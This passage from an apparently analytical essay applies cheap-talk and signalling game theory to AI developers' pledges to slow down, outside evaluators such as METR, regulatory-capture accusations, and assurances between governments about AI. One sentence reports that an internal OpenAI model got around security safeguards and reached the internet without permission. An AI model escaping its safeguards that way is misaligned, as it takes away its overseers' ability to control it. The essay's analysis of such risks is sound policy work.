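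METR also disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing this awkward finding gave rivals some reason to trust METR's more favourable ones, because an evaluator that only repeated the company's statements would be little use to them.

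However, rivals received mostly conclusions. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

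The explanation is plausible, since a warning can provoke rivals into speeding up, as in Ding's model, but a company with something to hide could give the same explanation. A rival that distrusts Anthropic therefore has to trust METR instead, which should be easier because METR's evaluators have much less to gain from frightening a rival than Anthropic does. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they study.

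The accord may make such access less useful for telling companies apart. Reuters reported on 3 December that, according to the White House, the six signatories had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If they all do, a rival will learn little about a company's sincerity from its having an auditor. Anthropic's acceptance of evaluators in October would still be some evidence of sincerity, since it came before there was a deadline. But universal auditing is better for making cheating harder to hide, because that benefit doesn't depend on why a company let the auditors in.

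### How much did the delays cost?

Both leading companies have also delayed training, giving different reasons. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, Lotz reports. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, and Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

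If that is true, Anthropic's delay is the more informative one. A company that has just lost control of a model needs to find out why, so a company that fears catastrophe and one that cares only about winning would behave alike. Without an incident, the company that cares only about winning would have been less likely to wait. But it is Anthropic that claims there was no incident, and a rival can fully rely on that claim only if evaluators confirm it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

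During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and postponed full internal use of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times. Some of this would have been worth doing even in a race, because the company that is ahead has the most to lose from theft. The work therefore made the delay more useful but also a weaker sign of fear.

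The 14-day waiting period is shorter than Amodei's own proposal for the industry, which The Straits Times reports was 60 to 90 days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal that someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon should slow from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, written after the second essay, Häggström (2026) says 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough for AI to improve itself to an extremely dangerous level. Waiting 14 days after each would add at most 84 days, whereas waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

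Even 84 days probably overstates the effect. If AI roughly doubles the speed of Anthropic's research, as METR's finding suggests, then a company that gave up all AI assistance for 14 days would still make about seven days' worth of its usual progress, so the rule would delay it by about a week per model. Anthropic gives up only its newest model and can keep using the previous one, so its delay should be shorter, unless the new model is dramatically better at research. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as aimed at capabilities, though embedded evaluators could report on how it makes those decisions.

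The example with L shows roughly how much a developer would have to give up to send a signal that separates the types completely. Suppose a rival will hold back if it believes the developer and race if it doesn't. A dominant racer with an L of 20 would give up as much as 5.88 to be believed, the same amount that a punishment would have to exceed to stop it from pledging. The most tempted dominant racer, with an L just under 30, would give up about 6.08. A sincere developer with an L of 40 would give up as much as 7.28, its gain from replacing a mutual race with mutual restraint. The sincere developer would therefore send a signal that no dominant racer would send only if it had to give up between 6.08 and 7.28. Winning alone is worth 10, so the sender must give up more than 60% of the value of that prize.

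A week of lost progress is far less than that, and six weeks would be enough only if the race were close enough for six weeks to decide it. A smaller sacrifice can still distinguish a frightened developer from a racer if it hurts the racer more, which is likely when the time goes to safety work that only the frightened developer values. Even so, a rival should treat Anthropic's delays as only modest evidence that Anthropic cares about more than speed, because a racer might well accept the same delays to get its rival to slow down.

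### Why a new model doesn't break the pledge

The new models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in the autumn shouldn't change a rival's confidence that their talk of slowing down was sincere. By December, the developers had made no agreement on speed and could not verify one another's speed, so neither condition of Anthropic's June promise had been met. Sincere and insincere companies alike would have kept releasing models.

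Release dates are also a poor measure of pace. A company may finish training a model months before releasing it. If it delays the release but uses the model internally to build the next one, it hasn't slowed its research. METR's measurement is closer to what matters. A single assessment can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after making its promises, but a later one using the same methods could.

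Continued racing does limit how frightened a company can be. In the example, a developer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to show restraint will race only if its L is below about 54. If it puts the chance at 20%, it will race with an L of up to about 95. If a company says that it is terrified and that its rivals would probably join a slowdown, racing at full speed is consistent only if it is less afraid or less trusting than it claims.

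If each company waits for the others, all of them can keep using that excuse and claim to be sincere indefinitely. But a rival can ask whether a company is trying to bring about the conditions it has set. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies can discuss safety, and says that governments need only permit the talks. Constantin notes that the European Union has been unable to grant comparable individual exemptions since 2004. Competition law may therefore explain some of the delay in reaching an agreement.

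Amodei has also called for federal legislation that would bind Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, he wants it to leave states mostly free to set stricter rules, and doesn't want companies that comply to escape liability for the harm they cause. But the payoffs suggest that supporting such a law doesn't show whether a company would keep a promise without one. A dominant racer with an L of 20 would break a voluntary agreement, but because it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, it would welcome a law that held everyone back equally. A developer with an L of 40 would support the same law. If the law passed and worked, though, rivals would no longer need to know which companies would keep a promise without it.

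### What a rival could watch for

Once a rival has visibly slowed down, a developer with an L of 20 does better by racing, and one with an L of 40 does better by holding back. Nobody can observe that choice while all the companies are racing. To find out, a rival could slow down a little and see how the developer responds.

The 14-day rule may be more useful for this purpose than for slowing development. Because it delays progress by a week at most, OpenAI could adopt the same rule without risking much. If it did, and let evaluators confirm its compliance, Anthropic would have to decide whether to lengthen its own waiting period towards the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, as it has said it may do over time. A sincere company would have good reason to take the next step, while a racer would look for a reason to stay at 14 days. At each step, the companies could also punish cheating by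 going back to the previous one, which they couldn't do after a single decision to pause or race.

A patient racer could pass this test by matching several small steps to lull its rival, then break away when a large lead was within reach. Small steps are also weak evidence about the decision that matters most, whether a company would shelve a finished model that was both dangerous and very profitable. A company that did so while its rivals kept selling theirs would give up far more than it has in any delay so far.

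Anthropic faces an earlier test in January. It has said it will extend the pretraining delay then if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic will judge that progress itself, so its rivals will learn little if it resumes on schedule. They would learn more if Anthropic let METR's evaluators publish what it had set out to fix before training resumed and how much of that was still unfinished.

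## When are professions of caution pure strategy?

Some critics think Anthropic's warnings are a business strategy, so they see no point in waiting to see whether it keeps its word. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, calls this regulatory capture: getting a government to write rules that protect a company from its competitors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Sacks repeated the accusation in August. On this account, Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply with them.

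A statement is pure strategy if the speaker would make it regardless of what it believed or planned. (In game theory, the phrase instead means a choice made without randomising.) A statement can benefit the speaker without being pure strategy. A smoke alarm manufacturer profits from warning people about house fires, but it may also sincerely worry about them. Its warning is pure strategy only if it would issue the same warning even if it believed that houses hardly ever burn.

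Nobody outside a company can observe what it would have said if it had believed something else. A rival can only ask whether a company that didn't fear the risks of AI would also have gained by making the same statement. If so, the rival has good reason to discount the statement, but this doesn't prove that the company lied.

### What the critics allege

Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, so he doesn't accuse him of pure strategy. But he says Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf sees Amodei's plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expects the company to revise them when they get in its way. In terms of the earlier example, this puts Amodei's L above zero but not very high. The point about going public is weaker than it looks, since a frightened company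 that expects its rivals to race also needs money.

The writer Cory Doctorow doubts the danger itself, calling worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy" in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*. He explains the financial motive in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). Investors value a growing company far more highly than one that has filled its market, so executives always need a story about what will grow next. This motive fits the older technology giants better than Anthropic, whose annualized revenue, according to Kahn, had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's $965 billion valuation assumes a lot more growth.

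The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a different complaint, comparing calls for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition. He argued that people who hoped to profit from the rules had taken over other people's genuine concerns (Fortune, 2023). In the podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), his business partner Ben Horowitz discusses the push to restrict open models and what would happen if a few labs came to dominate. Fudenberg and Koh cite Horowitz and Doctorow for the warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

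*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, calls Amodei's proposals regulatory capture "regardless of" his motives. It compares them to an approval process for generic drugs that drug companies have designed and that is too costly for any generic to pass. The charge gives legislators a good reason to read the proposals carefully, but it doesn't help a rival judge whether Amodei is frightened, because a sincere person can also propose a rule that protects incumbents.

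The critics have interests as well. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI start-ups, and Nvidia, whose chief executive organised the July letter in support of open models, sells the chips that run them. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) lists the positions that companies took that month, and most of them suited the company's business. That alone doesn't prove the positions were pure strategy, because nearly everyone in the debate has a position that suits their interests.

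### Who gains from sounding afraid?

A fearless company might call for caution to slow its rivals. A leader gains most from a freeze that preserves its lead, and a laggard from a pause that binds only whoever is ahead. The terms of a proposal are therefore better evidence of a company's motives than the call itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the other firm catches up, so a leader that proposed this would give up most of the strategic gain. In July, Amodei asked for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques (training one model on another's outputs) that help China build powerful open-weight models. A fearless leader would want those controls too, because they slow its rivals and do it little harm, but it would have less reason to want a limit on its own rate of progress.

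Rules that burden competitors more than the company calling for them mainly help a leading company, which can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. Amodei replied to Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below some level of revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei had already stressed sparing smaller companies before the August argument, in an essay that Lawfare discusses.

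The exemptions are a fair answer about start-ups, but they don't help a large company that is slightly behind. A press report quoted by Techdirt describes executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta who feared that tighter restrictions would cement the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI. The exemptions also don't settle the argument about open models. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, Anthropic says that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But a test that every frontier model must pass before release could still burden developers who publish their weights more than others, because they can't withdraw a model afterwards. To assess the charge, an observer would need to estimate how much each proposed rule would burden Anthropic compared with its nearest competitors.

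A warning can also advertise the speaker's power. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* argues that nothing appeals to investors and future employees like a machine that might become superintelligent. Such advertising should help a laggard most, since a leader can point to its products. Timing is one kind of evidence about whether a warning is hype. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing". Outside testing is better evidence, because a true boast isn't hype, whatever the motive. METR found that AI had nearly doubled the rate at which Anthropic's models improve, which counts against the accusation. The call to slow down also counts against it to some extent, since a company selling a growth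 story would do better to describe the same power and promise to use it quickly.

Amodei called the public's dislike of AI "a crisis of trust" and rejected the idea that AI leaders' warnings were the main reason for it. He thought the most accurate criticism of companies including his own was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

Professed caution may also attract staff, especially to a laggard that can't match the leader's pay. But recruits soon see how the company operates. A company that hired them under false pretences should lose more of them than a sincere one, particularly those who joined because of safety. An observer could compare these departures across companies. A single resignation, like that of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September, is weak evidence of insincerity, since people also leave sincere companies when they think the danger is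 too great.

Finally, a company may promise to behave well to avoid regulation. The leading company has the most to gain, because rules for frontier models apply to it first. Karpf suspects Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, and cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive in holding companies liable for harm. The obvious evidence is how a company responds to proposed binding laws. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic had backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that it was time for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. This support is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid regulation, but a company seeking regulatory capture would do the same.

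If a critic counts a company's support for a law as regulatory capture and its opposition as evasion, nothing the company does could refute the accusation. Karpf avoids this by saying that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. If Anthropic campaigned for a rule that burdened it more than its rivals, Karpf would be wrong.

### A selfish reason to want rules for everyone

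*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which companies want common rules but are neither public-spirited nor fraudulent. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building human-level AI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays the AI's arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, and doom becomes more likely if one of them succeeds.

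There is also a critical number of firms above which competition makes human-level AI so dangerous that achieving it has a negative expected value. Firms race anyway, for much the same reason as in Tan's "suicide region". A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

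Such a firm can warn of catastrophe, spend billions on racing and ask for regulation without contradicting itself. It wants a rule because without one it must sacrifice safety to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that calls for industry-wide rules need not be either public-minded or deceptive. The firm in the model acts from self-interest, which includes fear of catastrophe.

However, the model doesn't rule out that the companies are seeking regulatory capture. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare. Below the critical number of firms, giving each firm more resources can also make doom less likely, because some of the extra money goes into safety. A leading firm that wanted fewer competitors and more public money could credibly cite these results. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too.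 A firm would therefore benefit as much from convincingly faking such a commitment as from making a real one.

Even a dominant racer would welcome a law that held everyone back equally, so how much a company would give up for a common rule is more informative than whether it supports one. In the example with the catastrophe loss L, replacing a mutual race with mutual restraint is worth 2.48 + 0.12L to each developer, or 2.48 to one that doesn't fear catastrophe (L = 0). A developer would accept terms that lowered its payoff by 5 only if its L were at least 21. If its L were also below 30, it would still be a dominant racer, but one that feared catastrophe.

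### Speaking to a rival and a regulator at once

The analysis so far has treated the rival as the only audience. But regulators, investors and recruits also read an essay like Amodei's, and they may react in ways the speaker dislikes. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* how the presence of one audience can make a speaker honest with another.

Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that knows its own profits. It wants a high credit rating, so in private it would always tell the rating agency that profits are high. It also wants modest wage demands, so in private it would always tell the union that profits are low. Neither listener can believe it. If the firm has to make one public statement to both, a lie that helps it with one listener hurts it with the other, so it may do best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

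In their model, the speaker knows which of two states is the true one. Write v for what it gains with one audience by being believed when it tells the truth instead of a lie, and w for the same gain with the other audience. Both can differ between the states, and a negative number means that lying pays. Full honesty is an equilibrium under these conditions:

- in private with the first audience, if v ≥ 0 in both states;
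- in private with the second audience, if w ≥ 0 in both states;
- in public, if v + w ≥ 0 in both states.

If the speaker would be honest with each audience in private, it will also be honest in public. The reverse doesn't hold, as the example of the firm with the union shows.

In an invented AI version, the speaker is either cautious and has found a serious danger, or reckless and has not found one. It can claim that there is a danger or deny it. If its rival believes the claim, the rival slows down, which raises either kind of speaker's payoff by 3. If a regulator believes the claim, it requires safety measures. These lower a reckless speaker's payoff by 4, because they interfere with its plans, but lower a cautious speaker's by only 1, because it would have taken most of them anyway. A denial changes nothing and has a payoff of 0.

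Now suppose the same measures hurt the speaker's rivals more than the speaker, and this advantage is worth 2 to the speaker. The table gives the speaker's payoff from claiming danger if the audience believes the claim.

| | To the rival alone | To the regulator alone | To both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Reckless | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Cautious, rules hurt rivals more | 3 | 1 | 4 |
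| Reckless, rules hurt rivals more | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Without the advantage, both kinds of speaker would privately tell the rival that there is danger and tell the regulator that there is none, so neither listener would learn anything. In public, only the cautious speaker would warn of danger. A rival that was 60% confident it faced a cautious speaker could therefore become 100% confident on hearing a public warning, even though the warning itself carries no penalty for the speaker.

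With the advantage, the reckless speaker gains 1 by making the claim in public. Both kinds of speaker now make it, so the rival's confidence stays at 60%. This is the most damaging form of the capture charge, and critics can make it without proving that Amodei is lying. In the example, public warnings stop being informative once the advantage is worth more than 1.

When the advantage is 2, a cautious speaker would gain 1 by privately warning the regulator of the danger, and a reckless one would lose 2, so the regulator can believe a private warning. It can't believe a public one, because in public the speaker is also trying to frighten its rival. Farrell and Gibbons call this loss of credibility subversion. It lasts until the advantage exceeds 4, when private warnings become worthless too. The rival might also learn of a private warning, because it would see any rule that followed and could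 work out what the regulator had heard.

The advantage can also come from investors or recruits. If they reward a frightening claim by more than 1, the reckless speaker will go public too, so the accusations of hype and capture are equivalent in this arithmetic. Foreign competition has the opposite effect. Sacks warns that a regulator for AI would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which wouldn't adopt the same constraints. If he is right, an American company that invites purely domestic rules gives its Chinese rivals an advantage, so they have more reason than its American rivals to believe its warning.

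The result also depends on regulation costing a reckless company more than a careful one. In June, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Willison (2026) quotes an argument from that month that labs recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, so every week of delay costs them money. A blunt restriction like this costs careful and reckless companies about the same. If it cost each company 2 in the example, both would still make the public claim, and if it cost each 4, neither would. Rules that require specific safety work do more to keep public warnings honest, because a careful company has already done some of that work.

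A second opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, blames the company's warnings for growing government control over new models, but also accuses the company of a regulatory capture scheme. Both could be true if the scheme failed. But Anthropic repeated its warnings in July and September, after the June restriction had shown what a worried government might do. Either a cautious company or a reckless one that expected the advantages to outweigh the disadvantages would have done so.

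Silence can appeal to both kinds of speaker. Suppose the rival is already worried enough to slow down, but the regulator isn't worried enough to act. By saying nothing, either speaker gets 3 from the rival and loses nothing to the regulator. A cautious speaker with no extra advantage would get only 2 from an honest public warning. Farrell and Gibbons find that a speaker in this position may prefer to reveal nothing, so a rival can't safely infer from a company's silence that it has nothing to fear.

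### Tests of sincerity, and how to pass them dishonestly

Lawyers and historians give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. "No lab" includes OpenAI, so a regulator or someone suing the company could use the statement against it. But the phrase also embarrasses OpenAI's competitors equally. And Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at the time, and a company that is behind may want everyone to slow down. A strategist can appear to speak against its own interest by admitting faults that the public already knows about or that all its competitors share. Such an admission is strong evidence only if it hurts the speaker with some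 important audiences more than it helps with others.

Comparing what a company says in private with what it says in public seems more promising, but outsiders mostly have to rely on rumour. Baker said on a podcast that several people had told him Amodei believed Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself hadn't directly addressed it. An observer can learn little from this exchange about what Amodei believes.

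Even a real discrepancy between public and private statements also doesn't show which one is false. In the first two rows of the table, a cautious speaker tells the truth in public but plays down the danger to the regulator in private, because it loses 1 if the regulator believes the danger is real. Someone who obtained the private conversation might wrongly conclude that the public warning was the lie. Discussions among colleagues are better evidence, since staff who plan a project need an accurate idea of its risks. A strategist can prepare for this by writing every internal memo as if a court might read it, though a large company would find that hard to keep up.

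Embedded evaluators might hear such discussions. Karpf doubts they would stay independent, because they will either earn what Anthropic's staff earn, with money from people invested in Anthropic, or earn far less and eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over its warning threshold is some evidence against Karpf's view, but one disagreement in the first few weeks can't show what evaluators will do after several years.

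Another test is whether a company keeps saying the same thing when its position in the race changes. Anthropic's position changed a great deal in 2026, and so did its requests. It had supported transparency laws in 2025, and by June 2026 it wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In between, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It was now asking more of the industry while promising less by itself, as Sacks would expect of a company that had taken the lead. But Amodei's explanation was that the risks had become clear, and models did become more capable over the same months. The change fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right. It would be more revealing if Anthropic fell behind and still asked for the same rules, including any that favour the leader.

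A strategist can easily keep calling for a slowdown in general terms whether it is behind or ahead, because a slowdown could help it either catch up or protect its lead. It is harder to keep supporting specific terms, such as who has to slow down first and who may catch up, so a strategist that wanted to seem consistent would stay vague about them.

Admissions about the speaker's own plans are the most useful of these tests to a rival, because they bear directly on what the speaker will do, and a dominant racer loses by revealing a plan that would make its rival race. Amodei's rejection of a pause in November was such an admission, but it probably also reassured investors and the White House, so a racer might have made it too. An unwelcome detail that no other audience would reward is stronger evidence, such as how much computing power a company means to use for its next model, or what would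 make it abandon a joint slowdown. A strategist can still pass by admitting only what rivals would soon find out anyway, and using the trust this builds to make a larger lie believable.

Passing all four tests may be little better evidence of sincerity than passing one, because a strategist with a good communications department will probably prepare for all of them at once. Suppose that 80% of sincere companies and 50% of strategists pass each test, and that a rival is initially 60% confident that a company is sincere. If the results were independent, passing all four would raise the rival's confidence to 91%. If every company either passes all four or fails all four, at the same rates, the rival's confidence should rise only to 71%, as it would after a single test.

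## Can governments inform one another by unverified assurances about AI?

No higher authority can punish a government for breaking a public commitment, as a government can punish a company. When the United States and China discuss AI, each also has to consider that the other may be planning to use AI as a weapon. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether rivals in this position can learn anything from each other's words.

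Fearon (1995) makes the sceptical case in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They could find it by telling each other how strong they are and what they would fight for, but each has a reason to misrepresent itself because it also wants a better share.

In an invented example, state A can seize part of a territory worth 100, and state B must then accept the loss or fight for the whole territory. Each would win a war half the time. War costs A 20, and it costs B 10 if B is resolute or 40 if B is reluctant. A war is therefore worth 40 on average to a resolute B and 10 to a reluctant one. If A seizes 60, B accepts either way. If A seizes 90, only a reluctant B accepts, and a war with a resolute B is worth 30 to A. If A is 60% sure that B is reluctant, seizing 90 is worth 66 on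 average, which is more than the 60 A could take without a war, so A seizes 90 and runs a 40% risk of war.

Now suppose B announces what it would fight for before A makes its demand. If A took only 60 after hearing a tough announcement, a reluctant B would make the same announcement to keep 40 instead of 10. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war stays at 40%. Fearon proves that costless announcements fail in this way in every equilibrium of his model in which A doesn't choose its demand at random. The logic is the same as in Baliga and Morris's result, except that Fearon's states exaggerate their willingness to fight, while a state in an AI race would exaggerate its willingness to hold back.

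Fearon illustrates the problem with the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor also concealed how strongly he backed Austria, partly so that Germany wouldn't look like the aggressor.

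Fearon also describes a problem that honest talk can't solve. Two states may understand each other perfectly and still fight because one of them would later gain by breaking any deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both problems could cause a war before one state develops superintelligence, and that the second is more serious.

### A reputation worth keeping

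Fearon allows that talk may work if states face similar disputes often enough to build reputations. Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) develops this idea in a model where states meet repeatedly and care more about some disputes than others. If rivals catch a state bluffing, they are less likely to believe it in the near future. This gives states a reason to admit when a dispute is minor, and because they do, rivals believe them when they say a dispute is vital.

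Suppose a state gains 2 by bluffing in a minor dispute, and its rival discovers the bluff half the time. If the rival discovers it, nobody believes the state in the next five disputes. On average, one of those five is vital, and being believed in a vital dispute is worth 10. The state therefore loses 5 on average by bluffing, more than the 2 it gains, so it tells the truth.

The AI examples lacked this kind of punishment, which falls only on a state that lied. The United States and China also negotiate over trade, minerals and military crises, so a lie about AI could hurt either of them in those talks. But the loss would have to be large. In the example with the catastrophe loss L, a dominant racer with an L of 20 gains 5.88 if its rival believes a false pledge. If it has a one in four chance of being caught, and only after the race is over, the damage to its reputation must exceed 23.5 to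 deter the lie, whereas winning alone is worth 10.

The statement remains costless, because the state loses only through what its listeners later believe. It stops being cheap talk if the government deposits something it will forfeit for breaking its word, or signs a treaty with enforceable penalties. Sartori's theory also doesn't depend on voters punishing a leader who bluffs. It applies only when lies are discovered, so it offers little support for an assurance such as "we have no secret training project", which a rival might never be able to check.

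### Risking the other side's reaction

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately, and as delicately as it could, that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality. Germany moved no troops, and it worded its answer too vaguely to put much of its reputation at stake. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

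*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) explains why the answer was informative. Both governments knew that even a veiled threat might drive Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy. Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria.

Trager's model has three stages:

1. One state makes a costless threat or stays quiet.
2. The other decides whether to go ahead with what it was planning, and whether to prepare for a conflict.
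3. Each decides whether to go to war.

A threat may win a concession, but it may also lead the other state to arm, find allies or strike first. Suppose it wins a concession 60% of the time and provokes a hostile alliance 40% of the time, and the alliance lowers the threatening state's payoff by 3. If the concession is worth v, the threat's average payoff is 0.6v − 1.2. A state that values the concession at 1 does better by staying quiet, while one that values it at 5 makes the threat. A listener can therefore infer from the threat that the issue matters to the state that made it.

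In Trager's example, a message is a costly signal if a state has to pay $100 to send it. A message that is free to send but leads the listener to take $100 from the sender is still costless, because the loss comes from the listener's decision. Germany's reply would have become a costly signal if Germany had also mobilised troops.

In the model, silence can also mislead. A state that is fully prepared to fight may say nothing in order to catch its rival unprepared, even though a warning would sometimes have prevented the war. A government ready to sabotage a rival's AI data centres might keep quiet for the same reason.

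This is hard to apply to assurances about AI because Bismarck's Germany was making a threat. An assurance of restraint makes the listener relax, which every speaker wants, sincere or not, so giving one carries no risk. On Trager's account, China would learn more from "we would treat a secret superintelligence project as a threat to our survival" than from "we would never use AI against you".

An assurance can be risky to give if it exposes a weakness. *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020) discusses Trager's later book, *Diplomacy*, which describes a state that seeks better relations with one power because it expects a war with another. The state is believable because the power it approaches can exploit its predicament. A government would take a similar risk if it privately told its rival that it had lost control of a military AI system and asked for help.

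One reviewer, Brian Rathbun, doubts that a purely rational state would react to a threat by wrecking cooperation that benefits it, and thinks the mechanism depends on human anger. Trager replies that the mechanism only requires states to have certain expectations of one another. The great powers of the nineteenth century had long experience of each other's reactions, but the United States and China have much less experience of how the other side would react to a threat about AI, so such threats are harder to interpret and riskier to make.

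### Did private words change beliefs?

Historians can sometimes see what officials concluded from a rival's words. For his book, Trager collected the inferences about other powers' intentions in documents that the British Foreign Office circulated between 1855 and July 1914. Many more of these inferences came from diplomacy than from military factors such as weapons programmes. Sartori, another reviewer, cautions that foreign ministry staff naturally write about diplomacy, and that officials also write to persuade colleagues and impress superiors.

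Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union pressed the Western powers over their position in West Berlin. They compared private Soviet and East German statements in 3,977 State Department documents, public statements in 10,715 broadcasts and press reports, and American perceptions in 3,726 White House documents. They coded about 1,900 passages by hand, then trained a statistical model to find signs of Soviet resolve in the rest. The table shows the rise, relative to the weekly average, in White House documents expressing a belief in Soviet resolve.

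| One additional signal | Immediate rise | Long-run rise |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private statement by a senior official | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public statement by a senior official | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

The effect of public statements was too small to distinguish from zero. Katagiri and Min think private messages worked better because they had one audience, while public statements had several and so gave a more confused impression. The findings from the two archives are compatible, since words can account for most of what officials infer even if a single action impresses them more than a single statement.

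The Berlin study measured how signs of Soviet resolve affected American perceptions, so it can't show that a private promise of restraint would work as well. It also infers influence from timing, but a tense week could by itself produce both more private threats and more worried memos. Still, it gives some reason to think Washington or Beijing would learn more from a private conversation about AI than from a speech.

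### Two statements about nuclear war

Governments have talked about a shared catastrophe before. In Geneva in November 1985, at the first meeting of American and Soviet leaders in six years, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither side would seek military superiority.

Reagan had been using the sentence about nuclear war since 1982, but each government had reason to wonder whether the other thought it could win one. A leaked Pentagon planning document from Reagan's first term had said that American forces must be able to prevail in a long nuclear war. Soviet listeners learned from the joint statement that Reagan would publicly reject that idea alongside their own leader, and Americans learned that Gorbachev would do the same.

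Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 joint statement that a nuclear war must never be fought didn't prove that either man meant it. A government planning a surprise attack would have signed too, because it would want its victim to relax. Their promise not to seek military superiority was even weaker evidence, since each side could claim its new weapons were only catching up, and Reagan continued his missile defence programme. The treaty they signed in 1987 was stronger evidence, because it required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and let inspectors watch. The 1985 statement may have helped them reach that treaty, but nobody can know whether they would have reached it anyway.

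On 3 January 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated the sentence in a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. The sentence was familiar by then, and refusing to sign would have been more surprising than signing, so listeners could learn little from the signatures about which governments were peaceful.

Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Vladimir Putin put its nuclear forces on a special alert. This didn't strictly contradict the statement, because a leader can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and use that belief to frighten other countries out of intervening. But it would have been a mistake to infer from a shared fear of catastrophe that Russia would be restrained in general. China kept expanding its arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated at more than 400 warheads in 2022 and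 more than 600 by 2024. Agreement that AI must not escape human control would likewise not reveal how fast each country means to develop it.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI

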